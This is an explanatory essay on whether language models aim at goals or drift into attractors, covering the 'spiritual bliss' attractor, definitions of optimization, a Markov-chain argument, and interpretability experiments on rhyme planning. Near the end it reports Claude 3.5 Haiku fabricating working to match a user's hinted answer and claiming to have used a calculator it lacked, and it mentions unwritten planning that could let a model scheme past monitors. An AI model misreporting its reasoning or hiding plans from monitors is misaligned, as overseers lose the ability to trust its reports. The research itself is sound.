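# Can a represented target tell goals from attractors in generated text?

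## What is the difference between a goal and an attractor, and what is the proposed test?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its text sometimes reaches the same end point from many different beginnings. One possible reason is that the model internally represents the end point and picks its words to get there, which is roughly what people mean by having a goal. Another is that each step makes a further step in the same direction a little more likely, so the text drifts to the end point although nothing in the model represents it. The end point is then only an attractor, which in the mathematics of dynamical systems is a state or cycle that a process tends to enter and stay in from many starting points. The difference matters for prediction because when something blocks the usual route, a system with a goal may find another,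 but a system that is only drifting probably will not.

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. When two copies of the model talked to each other with no set task, they soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100% of conversations. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 transcripts, about 96 times each on average. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The state is not unique to Claude. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that four of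 seven models, from four developers, settled into it.

The writer Scott Alexander has proposed an explanation for how the conversation gets there without either speaker steering it. In his account, which comes up in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic researchers, a slight inclination, such as Claude's towards being nice and helpful, grows stronger as copies of the model respond to one another. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, mention the same idea as a potential mechanism but add that the phenomenon remains poorly understood. If this explanation is right, a reply at turn five need not contain any trace of where the conversation will be at turn thirty. But a speaker who likes contemplation and deliberately steers the conversation there could produce much the same transcripts.

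### How a model writes, and who is speaking

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nothing in this loop refers to the end of the sentence or the conversation. The simplest guess is improvisation, in which the network works out each token from the text so far and the last word of a line isn't determined until the text reaches that point.

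The network has a stack of layers, and at each layer and token position it produces a list of numbers called an activation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind of component that processes information within a position and another, attention, that moves information between positions. Attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones, so something worked out at the end of one line is still available while the model writes the next. A plan could therefore exist in the activations without ever appearing in the text.

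Raw activations are hard to interpret because a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for one recognisable concept, such as rabbits or the end of a sentence. Lindsey and colleagues trained an auxiliary network that re-expresses part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation in 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They concede that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

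The network is distinct from the character, the speaker whose words the network is producing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) contains an early and rather strict version of this distinction, in which the underlying simulator has "no agency of its own", while a character it plays can appear to have beliefs and goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to present-day assistants. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters from its first training data, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account, describes users as talking to this character and not to the AI itself. Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is also agency outside the character.

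A character's declared wish doesn't show that the character is steering toward it. Chekhov's three sisters long for Moscow through four acts and never go there. The wish is part of the text, and the network may or may not contain something that represents the wish coming true and helps to bring it about. Finding out whether a character is steering toward that outcome therefore requires looking at the network's activations.

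The word "attractor" applies only loosely to a text, which keeps getting longer and so cannot literally return to a state or stay in one. Instead, some description of the text settles. In the smallest example, a model that has written the same token several times in a row tends to predict that token again, which reinforces the repetition. In conversations, the description may be a topic, a tone or a position in a numerical space of meanings. The set of starting points from which a process ends up in a given attractor is its basin of attraction. For a ball in a valley, the basin is the valley. Ko and Geiping use the term "attractor-like basins" by analogy for the regions of a numerical space of meanings where each model's conversations with itself tend to end.

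### Reading activations and changing them

Four tools supply nearly all of the evidence about planning.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information out of activations. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses the standard linear form, which multiplies the activation *h* by a learned matrix *W*, adds a learned vector *b*, and turns the result into a probability for each token, softmax(*Wh* + *b*). A probe that predicts a later word well shows that information about the word is present at that point, but not that the network uses it.

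Steering means adding a vector to activations, or scaling features up or down, to see how the output changes. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) build the vector from two sets of prompts, such as questions that invite the answer "heart" and questions that invite "eye". They subtract the average activation for the first set from the average for the second, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add the result at a single token position.

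In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two prompts, takes the activation at one layer and position from the second run, substitutes it into the first, and checks whether the output now follows the second prompt. A planning site is a layer and position where changing the later word represented there changes what the model writes.

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others, and finally to the chosen token, on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compute it on a more interpretable stand-in for the model, so they treat it as a source of hypotheses and check these by intervening in the model itself. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

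### Two definitions and a ball

Alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend, has two well-known definitions of optimization. One includes simple attractors and the other excludes them.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, regardless of how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the behavioural objective, which is whatever a system appears to be optimizing, from the mesa-objective,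 which a trained network actually uses in its own search. Every object has a behavioural objective, if only that of behaving as it does, but a network has a mesa-objective only if it runs such a search. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, though they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, drops the internal requirement. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad basin of attraction to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed on the way. One example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly steps down the slope of (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, it still converges on the same answer. Flint says that such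 systems are what dynamical systems theory calls systems with one or more attractors.

A ball released anywhere on the slopes of a valley rolls to the bottom, even if it is nudged on the way. Flint counts the ball and the valley as a weak optimizing system. Under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, neither is an optimizer, because neither contains an objective or compares alternatives. If a robot that plans how to get the ball to the bottom is added, both definitions apply, even though the end point and the basin are the same. In Flint's framework, the systems with and without the robot differ in degree. A barrier across the slope would stop a ball without the robot, but a clever enough robot would lift the ball over, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance.

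| System | Optimizer for Hubinger and colleagues? | Optimizing system for Flint? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No, it contains no objective | Yes, weakly |
| Ball, valley and planning robot | Yes, the robot | Yes, more robustly |
| Growing tree | No, it follows heuristics that evolution selected | Yes, it regrows after damage |
| Bottle cap | No, it runs no search | No, water that gets out does not go back in |
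| Planning robot too weak to move a ball on flat ground | Yes, the robot | No, the ball stays where it is |

The weak robot is the opposite of the lone ball. It has an objective and searches for ways to achieve it, but the world does not move toward that objective. So neither definition is a stricter version of the other.

The bliss conversations may meet one definition without meeting the other. For Flint, they count as an optimizing system to the extent that they end up in the same place despite interference. There is some evidence that they do. Anthropic also found the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. That is a noticeable share, though in the other 87% the task evidently kept the conversation from reaching that state. For Hubinger and colleagues, this rate would not settle the question, because the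 answer depends on what the network computes.

Some theorists find the permissive verdict unhelpful. *Defining optimization* treats attractors as "boring optimization" because most attempted definitions include them, while most people care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if its internals can be separated into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. It conjectures that systems which behave as if they had a goal will usually turn out to be built this way, at least when the goals are complicated enough and the environments varied enough. If so, behaviour would be a fair guide to mechanism. But the essay doesn't specify how complicated or varied is enough, and it notes that a maze-solver can work either by systematic search or by a good set of rules of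 thumb.

### The three-part test

The proposed test for language models keeps the internal question and narrows it until an experiment can answer it. It concerns a continuation target, a later state of the text that the model represents before the text gets there. The model is aiming at that state, according to the test, if three things hold:

1. An activation encodes a state that the text has not yet reached.
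2. The activation causes that state to come about, so that changing the activation changes where the text ends up.
3. The activation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to that state.

The second part is forward planning and the third is backward planning. Lindsey and colleagues used both names for what they found when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhymes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) made them conditions that any claim of hidden planning should meet. They require a representation present after *n* tokens to cause a specific token or concept at position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1, and also to cause a context in which that token or concept fits. Maar and colleagues use "forward planning" slightly differently, for the creation of the early representation alone, and add the causal requirement when they define successful planning.

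The test requires all three conditions because encoding alone is too easy to satisfy, and adding the causal condition still admits cases that look little like aiming. For encoding, Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, yet the task needs no planning, because each number follows from the one before. The causal condition can be met just as easily. After the words "The capital of Texas", a network may already represent Austin, and removing that representation would stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the network can predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital of anything, so it has not chosen that word to lead up to "Austin".

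In the positive example, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". English requires "an" before a vowel sound, so the model can choose the right article for the right reason only if something in it already favours "accountant" over, say, "bookkeeper". The model passes all three parts of the test if an accountant feature is active before the article, that feature causes the model to produce "accountant", and suppressing it makes "an" less likely. The two words are adjacent, but the later one has still influenced the earlier one, which would not happen under pure improvisation.

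The causal parts of the test resemble a property that Flint calls retargetability. A small edit to the robot's memory gives it a different destination, and no comparably small edit does this for a rolling ball. Patching an activation is an edit of this kind. However, lifting the ball over a ridge into the next valley also changes where it ends up, and that alters the ball's position, not its aim. So the first part of the test, that the activation represents the later state and not just a present state that leads to it, matters more than it seems to. It helps if a feature represents the same thing in any context, as the planning features found by Hanna and Ameisen appear to do for the planned word. An accountant feature that responds to accountants in ordinary text is a better candidate for a target than an unlabelled pattern that happens to predict accountants.

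The test identifies a represented end that influences the steps leading to it. This is not enough to make a model an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, who require a search among alternatives and an objective that scores them. A network could pass with a single represented word and a learned habit of writing the kind of phrase that usually precedes it. But the test does exclude the attractors that Flint's definition includes, since the lone ball fails at the first step. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this kind of represented end matters for safety because planning that a model never writes down could allow it to scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output.

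A rough version of the experiment on the two copies of Claude would start early in a conversation, while they are still discussing how AI systems handle uncertainty. Researchers would look for an activation that encodes the meditative ending, replace it with one from a conversation heading toward a different ending, and check whether the ending changes and whether the turns in between change to prepare for the new one. If Alexander's feedback loop fully explains the meditative ending, researchers should find a current tone and a tendency to amplify it, but no represented ending to replace.

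### Two readings of "continuation target"

"Continuation target" can mean any later state of the text, such as a word, a topic, or a way for the conversation to end. In a narrower sense, the target is for the character itself to keep being written, so the character, through the network, chooses words that keep it in the text.

The narrow reading comes from speculation about very capable models. The essay *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it* asks the reader to imagine being a character who knows that a language model is generating the world from one word at a time, and that one of the words spoken near a microphone will determine which world comes next. A clever character would stand close to the microphone. It might also announce that the next two thousand pages will be its inner monologue, to get the space it needs. The essay predicts that characters with some knack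 for this will take up more and more of the text, but says that these are intuitions held without confidence.

Much of that argument holds even if no character has an aim. If some kinds of character happen to write in ways that make the model continue them, those kinds will become more common in a long text whether or not anything represents their survival. That would be selection, and it would produce an attractor. The question about the ball and the robot therefore comes up again under the narrow reading, and the same three-part test applies, with the character's later presence as the state to look for.

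When Anthropic gave the two copies of Claude Opus 4 the option of ending their conversation, they used it after about seven turns, usually with warm thanks and before the spiritual stage began. Characters trying to stay in the text would probably not do that. This is only slight evidence against such a goal, since it comes from behaviour in one setting and nobody examined the activations.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns the broad reading, specifically the planning of single words a short way ahead. In the article task, the planned word is two tokens away. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break where they looked for it.

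## Can the text alone show whether a model is aiming at something?

A model's text alone cannot prove that the model is aiming at something, no matter how much text we collect. The limit is mathematical, because for any process that chooses its words to reach a goal, there is another process that has no goal and produces exactly the same texts with the same probabilities. Collecting text is still much easier than applying the three-part test, which requires access to a network's activations and slow work to interpret them.

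### Text as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Text generation is a Markov chain if the state is the whole text so far, including the prompt. Each step adds one token, so the chain moves from a text *x* to a longer text *y* with probability *p*(*y*|*x*). In a conversation between two models, the state includes both models' words.

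Now choose an end state *A*. For the bliss conversations, *A* could stand for all finished transcripts that close on cosmic unity. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the chain will reach *A* from *x*. For a finished text, *h* is 1 if the text belongs to *A* and 0 if it doesn't. The values for unfinished texts follow by working backwards, with the sum running over all possible next states *y*:

*h*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) *h*(*y*)

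Every chain has such a function, whether or not anything computes it. For example, a ball bouncing down a bumpy slope has some probability of ending up in each valley below, but it contains no record of those probabilities.

Doob's transform, named after the mathematician Joseph Doob, uses *h* to turn an aimless chain into one that always reaches *A*:

*p*ₕ(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*) *h*(*y*) / *h*(*x*)

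A step becomes more likely if it improves the chances of reaching *A*, and less likely if it worsens them. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper about making language models follow a formal grammar, uses Bayes' rule to derive the formula for text generation. The transformed probability is the probability that *y* comes next, given that the text will eventually reach *A*. The transformed probabilities add up to one because the sum of *p*(*y*|*x*) *h*(*y*) over the next states is *h*(*x*), as in the backward equation.

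For example, suppose a chain starts at *S* and goes to *a* or *b* with probability 0.5 each. From *a* it reaches *A* with probability 0.8, and from *b* with probability 0.2. Otherwise it ends in a different state, *Z*. So *h*(*a*) = 0.8, *h*(*b*) = 0.2, and *h*(*S*) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The transform gives:

- *p*ₕ(*a*|*S*) = 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8
- *p*ₕ(*b*|*S*) = 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.2
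- *p*ₕ(*A*|*a*) = 0.8 × 1 / 0.8 = 1
- *p*ₕ(*A*|*b*) = 0.2 × 1 / 0.2 = 1

The new chain takes the better route four times out of five, and it always reaches *A*, whichever route it takes. Someone watching it would probably say it was trying to get to *A*.

Counting runs gives the same numbers. In 1,000 runs of the original chain, about 500 go to *a*, of which 400 reach *A*, and about 500 go to *b*, of which 100 reach *A*. After discarding the 500 runs that missed, 400 of the remaining 500, or 80%, went through *a*. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (Coghi and Garrahan, 2025) shows that this agreement is general. Multiplying the transformed probabilities along a whole path cancels the intermediate values of *h*, leaving the path's original probability divided by *h* at the start, which is exactly its share among the successful runs.

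### Different mechanisms, identical text

At least three different systems could produce the conditioned chain. One is a fixed table that stores the four new probabilities. At *S* it tosses a coin with an 80% bias towards *a*, and nothing in that entry refers to *A*. Another system stores the original chain with its fair coin, calculates the chance of reaching *A* from each next state, and adjusts the coin accordingly. A third runs the original chain unchanged while a filter discards every run that fails to reach *A*. In this system, *A* has no effect on how the chain leaves *S*, and the surviving texts look purposeful only because the filter removed the others.

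Any given text has the same probability under all three, so even an unlimited number of transcripts would not show which mechanism produced them.

Engineers have built language systems that compute with *h*. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train "twist functions" that estimate from a partial text how well the finished text will score on some criterion, such as being a positive review. The system multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the twist function's value for the text with that token added. The ideal twist functions obey the same backward equation as *h*. The estimate of the future is a separate component of this system, so it can be found by inspecting the system.

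A plain next-token model can also be trained to imitate a system that scores whole texts. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes this as "compiling system 2 into system 1", after psychologists' names for deliberate and automatic thinking. It also cites a warning that the plain model may need to be much slower or much larger.

Size limits the argument. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a literal table for texts of only 20 tokens would need 10¹⁰⁰ rows, one for each text. No network stores that many, so a real model must compute its probabilities. But it can't compute *h* exactly either, because that would mean summing over every possible continuation. The realistic alternatives are a network that roughly estimates where the text could end up and a network that has learned good rules for choosing the next token in each type of context. The argument still applies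 to these two if their probabilities agree, although two approximations are less likely than two exact systems to agree everywhere.

Even someone who knows all the probabilities must still guess what the system would do without an aim to judge how strong the aim appears. Calling the 80% coin purposeful assumes that it would be fair if the system had no purpose. *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014) gives a more general transform in which *h* can be any positive function, with the results rescaled to add up to one. Under this transform, an 80% chance of *a* could come from a fair coin and a weight four times as large on *a* as on *b*, or from a coin that favours *b* four to one and a weight sixteen times as large on *a*. The weights could also be equal, in which case the 80% is just a habit.

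### Soft value functions

For a tuned model there is at least a natural baseline, the same model before tuning. Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they earn a high reward. They also subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this scheme gives each text *t* with reward *r*(*t*) the probability

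*p**(*t*) = *p*(*t*) exp(*r*(*t*)/β) / *Z*₀

where *Z*₀ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. They interpret the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to write only the highest-scoring text over and over.

Written out token by token, this is Doob's transform again. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) makes the link explicit, where *h*(*x*) is now the average of exp(*r*/β) over the original model's possible continuations from *x*. Reinforcement learning researchers usually work with *V*(*x*) = β log *h*(*x*), which they call the soft value function. It lies between the original model's average reward from *x*, which it approaches when β is large, and the highest reward available from *x*, which it approaches when β is small. The per-token formula in *Advantage Matching* (2026) has exp(*V*/β) where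 Doob's has *h*.

In the small example, if the reward is 1 for reaching *A* and 0 for reaching *Z*, and β is 0.5, the optimally tuned chain falls between the original chain and the conditioned one.

| Probability | Original chain | Optimally tuned, β = 0.5 | Conditioned on *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* goes to *a* | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| *a* goes to *A* | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| *b* goes to *A* | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
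| *S* reaches *A* by either route | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

As β gets smaller, the tuned chain approaches the conditioned one. An optimally tuned model therefore writes as if it knew the soft value of every partial text. It may not actually compute those values, because training rewards the text however the network produces it. Korbak and colleagues also point out that developers can approximate the same target distribution without tuning, for instance by generating texts with the original model and discarding the unacceptable ones. So the difference between the filter and the table also exists in ordinary engineering practice.

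### Does next-token prediction already involve looking ahead?

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, appear at first to give a more direct answer. An energy-based model scores a complete response and makes the response's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. It therefore considers the response as a whole, which a model that picks one token after another does not obviously do. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model nevertheless correspond exactly. Suppose the whole-response score is a sum of scores *r* for individual tokens. A next-token model will give every response the same probability if its own token scores are

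*q*(*x*, token) = *r*(*x*, token) + *V*(*y*)

where *y* is the text with the token added. Here *V*(*y*) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(*q*) over every token that could come after *y*, and it is zero once the response has ended. Since each of those *q* scores contains the next *V*, the term takes in all possible continuations. It is the soft value function with β set to 1.

This answers the objection that a model cannot plan because it only predicts the next token. Bachmann and Nagarajan had argued that the usual training objective is shortsighted. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective is fine, because its best solution already takes the future into account, but that this solution is hard to reach.

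However, the proof treats *q* and *r* as tables with a separate entry for every context. For real networks, Blondel and colleagues give only an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two models. The bound is 2*T* times the largest error in *q*, where *T* is the maximum length, so small errors can add up over long responses. Their experiments use models small enough to compute everything exactly. They also acknowledge that *q* must both score the current token and summarise every possible future, using only the text so far. The theorem does not cover whether training succeeds at this.

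Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about mechanism. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note in *From r to Q* that adding the same number to every token's score in a given context leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. We can therefore set the scores to the logarithms of the probabilities. Their exponentials then sum to one, so *V* is log 1, or zero, in every context. This removes the look-ahead term without changing the text. So the probabilities alone do not determine *V* or show that the network computes it.

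Rafailov and colleagues also show that every language model, even one stuck repeating a single word, is optimal for some reward, though perhaps a very irregular one. The energy-based description is similarly broad. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) applies it both to robots that plan their movements and to Hopfield networks, which are simple networks of linked on-off units. Because these descriptions fit systems that plan and systems that don't equally well, the fact that one fits a model isn't evidence that the model plans.

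### How far more behavioural tests can go

The two systems are equivalent only where they have the same probabilities, and one well-chosen prompt is enough to distinguish them. Suppose the prompt now includes an accurate notice that *a* no longer leads to *A*. A system that computes with *h* will compute *h*(*a*) as 0 and always go to *b*. The table has no row for this prompt, and if it falls back on the row for *S*, it will still go to *a* four times out of five.

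A bigger table could include a row for the new prompt too, but the number of rows needed grows quickly. If a tester can close any combination of 30 routes, there are about a billion possible notices. If a model much too small to hold a billion rows responds correctly to a random sample of these notices, it must be working out something about which routes are open. That would be good evidence of computation from behaviour alone, but it wouldn't identify the computation, because a general rule such as "avoid any route mentioned in a notice" might pass many of the same tests. The tester could check for such rules with further tests, such as notices saying that a route has reopened. Another useful test is to push a conversation off course and see whether it returns, although some attractors also recover.

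*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also concludes, through a more formal analysis, that behaviour narrows an AI system's possible beliefs and future behaviour to a range, but does not uniquely determine either. The paper derives inequalities that bound this range for any internal architecture, as long as some causal model of the world accounts for the system's behaviour. Underdetermination is therefore a matter of degree, and behavioural tests can still provide some evidence about aims.

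Such tests can be hard to interpret, though. If the system goes to *a* despite the notice, it may not be aiming at *A*, or it may be aiming at *A* but not believe the notice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that this problem is worse for language models than for animals. Researchers can be fairly confident that a dog wants food, so they can infer from its behaviour where it believes the food is. With a language model, they are usually unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

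### What internal evidence adds

No prompt can distinguish two systems that have the same probabilities in every context, but an intervention inside them sometimes can. Suppose the system that computes with *h* holds a description of *A* in memory, and a researcher replaces it with a description of *Z*. The new values are *h*(*a*) = 0.2 and *h*(*b*) = 0.8. The system now goes to *b* with probability 0.8, and it always reaches *Z*, whether it goes through *a* or *b*. This single edit changes both the destination and the step before it, which is what the causal parts of the three-part test check for. To get the same result from the table, the researcher would have to rewrite the rows for *S*, *a* and *b* separately.

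In a sense this is still a behavioural test, since the researcher watches what the system writes after the edit, but it is more informative because the edit puts the system in a condition that no prompt would produce. Prompting alone can separate two mechanisms only if someone thinks of a prompt on which they differ, whereas an activation that encodes *A* while the text is still at *S* could show up on an ordinary prompt. Researchers would still have to check that the same mechanism operates on other prompts.

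The edit works neatly because this imaginary system keeps *A* separate from the calculation. A network might instead learn only how promising each partial text is, as the twist functions of Zhao and colleagues do, and there might be no stored destination to replace. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this as a general problem for approaches that look inside a system, because many mechanisms can realise the same goal. Failing to find one of them is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal. The essay adds that a goal need not lie entirely inside the system. In the filter example, researchers could examine every part of the chain that writes the text and find no trace of *A*, because only the filter contains it.

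A successful intervention would also not show where the target came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses this problem in models that deceive after researchers give them a deceptive objective. Its experiments provide evidence about the mechanism behind the deception, but they do not show that the objective is the model's own, because the objective in the prompt is enough to explain the behaviour. The three-part test has the same limitation. If a user asks for a story that ends at the seaside and the model plans towards that ending, the model passes the test even though the user chose the target.

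## What did attribution graphs find when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyme?

Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it represented possible last words for that line. Those representations affected both the last word and the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found this in March 2025 by drawing an attribution graph and checking it by changing the model's activations. The result meets all three parts of the test, but only within one line of verse.

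### How to build an attribution graph

The auxiliary network that supplies the features is a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train it to reproduce the output of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the components that work within a single token position. Each transcoder feature reads the model's activation at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If *x*ₗ is the activation at layer *l*, the feature values *a*ₗ and the reconstructed MLP output *ŷ*ₗ are

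*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ *x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = Σ *D*ₖₗ *a*ₖ, summed over all layers *k* up to *l*

where *E* and *D* are learned matrices and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *ŷ*ₗ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for having many active features. About a hundred features end up active at each token position.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with the transcoder, this copy's most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions. So to study a particular prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in as extra terms. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) at their values from the original model's run. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt,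 though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The effects on a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can start at the chosen token and trace its causes back through the network. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then group related features by hand.

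The graph describes the stand-in, so the last step is to intervene in the real model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that group and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's top answer changed from "Austin" (98% probability) to "Sacramento" (97%). Their way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

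### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation, with the model combining the rhyme and the sense of the line only when it reached the last word. Instead, the graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token, the line break before the second line. The main path has three steps:

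1. At "it" in the first line, features for words that rhyme with that sound become active.
2. At the newline, these rhyme features activate features for candidate last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. After "starving", the candidate features activate other features that make the model write "rabbit".

The candidate features seem to be the ordinary features for those words rather than features specific to planning. For example, a "green" feature from another poem responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when misspelled. This helps with the first part of the test.

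To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers altered them at the newline, left the words "His hunger was like a starving" unchanged, and recorded what the model would write next.

| Change at the newline | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |
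| Suppress the rhyme with "it" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress that rhyme and inject a rhyme with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

In the second row, the model writes "like a starving habit" almost every time once the competing candidate is removed. The phrase makes little sense, so pure improvisation would not produce it. In the last two rows, the rhyme changes but the endings are still animals, so the sound and meaning of the last word appear to be partly separate influences.

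Lindsey and colleagues repeated the "green" injection at other tokens, one at a time, and it changed the last word only at the newline. The newline is therefore a planning site, unlike the tokens around it.

### Does the planned word shape the rest of the line?

The experiments so far show forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers drew a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. It contains the same "rabbit" features at the newline. They promote a group of features that are usually active just before comparisons such as "like a", which makes "like" more probable. A comparison is a convenient way to get from the man's hunger to a rabbit.

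When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit". The comparison to a rabbit disappeared, and the new wording suits "habit", the remaining candidate. The third part of the test requires this kind of change.

The researchers also had the model write the whole second line 500 times under each condition. With no intervention, 34% of the lines ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit". So the model still had several candidates at the newline, and the random choice of words along the way presumably helped determine which one it used. With "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed and "green" injected, 73% of the lines ended in "green", including "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". In the table above, where the line already began "like a starving", the three most likely endings under the same intervention all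 finished with "green", but their probabilities added up to only 41%. The model reached the injected word more easily when it could choose the words before it, as one would expect if it was writing towards that word.

Injecting "green" seems to do more than push the text towards the colour in general. A general push would probably work from more than one position, and it would not so reliably put the word at the end of the line. A few of the sampled lines do fit a general push, such as "to him it looked green and not red", which mentions green and then ends on another colour. However, only about 2% of the lines ended in "red".

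In the broadest test, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into each of 25 randomly sampled poems, and the model ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases. They print eight of the altered lines as successes, and none of them rhymes. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the eight ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word. The missing rhymes suggest that the rhyme scheme mainly determines the candidates, and that the model then follows the strongest one without checking again that it rhymes. However, the injections were very strong, up to fifteen times a feature's usual maximum in the couplet experiments, and a plan at its normal strength might not override the rhyme so easily.

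### Working backwards from a user's answer

In another case from the same paper, the target is the answer to a calculation. The problem involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. According to the graph, it divided the 4 from the user's hint by the 5 from the upcoming multiplication and wrote the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine. The next step of the written working then gave the user's answer.

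Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. More tellingly, when the researchers changed the answer in the hint, the model consistently wrote working that ended at the new answer. The researchers needed this check because the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, so 0.8 could have been a lucky guess.

The model did not work this way in two comparison cases. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it actually calculated the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. When asked for cos(23423) without a hint, it said it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of calculation.

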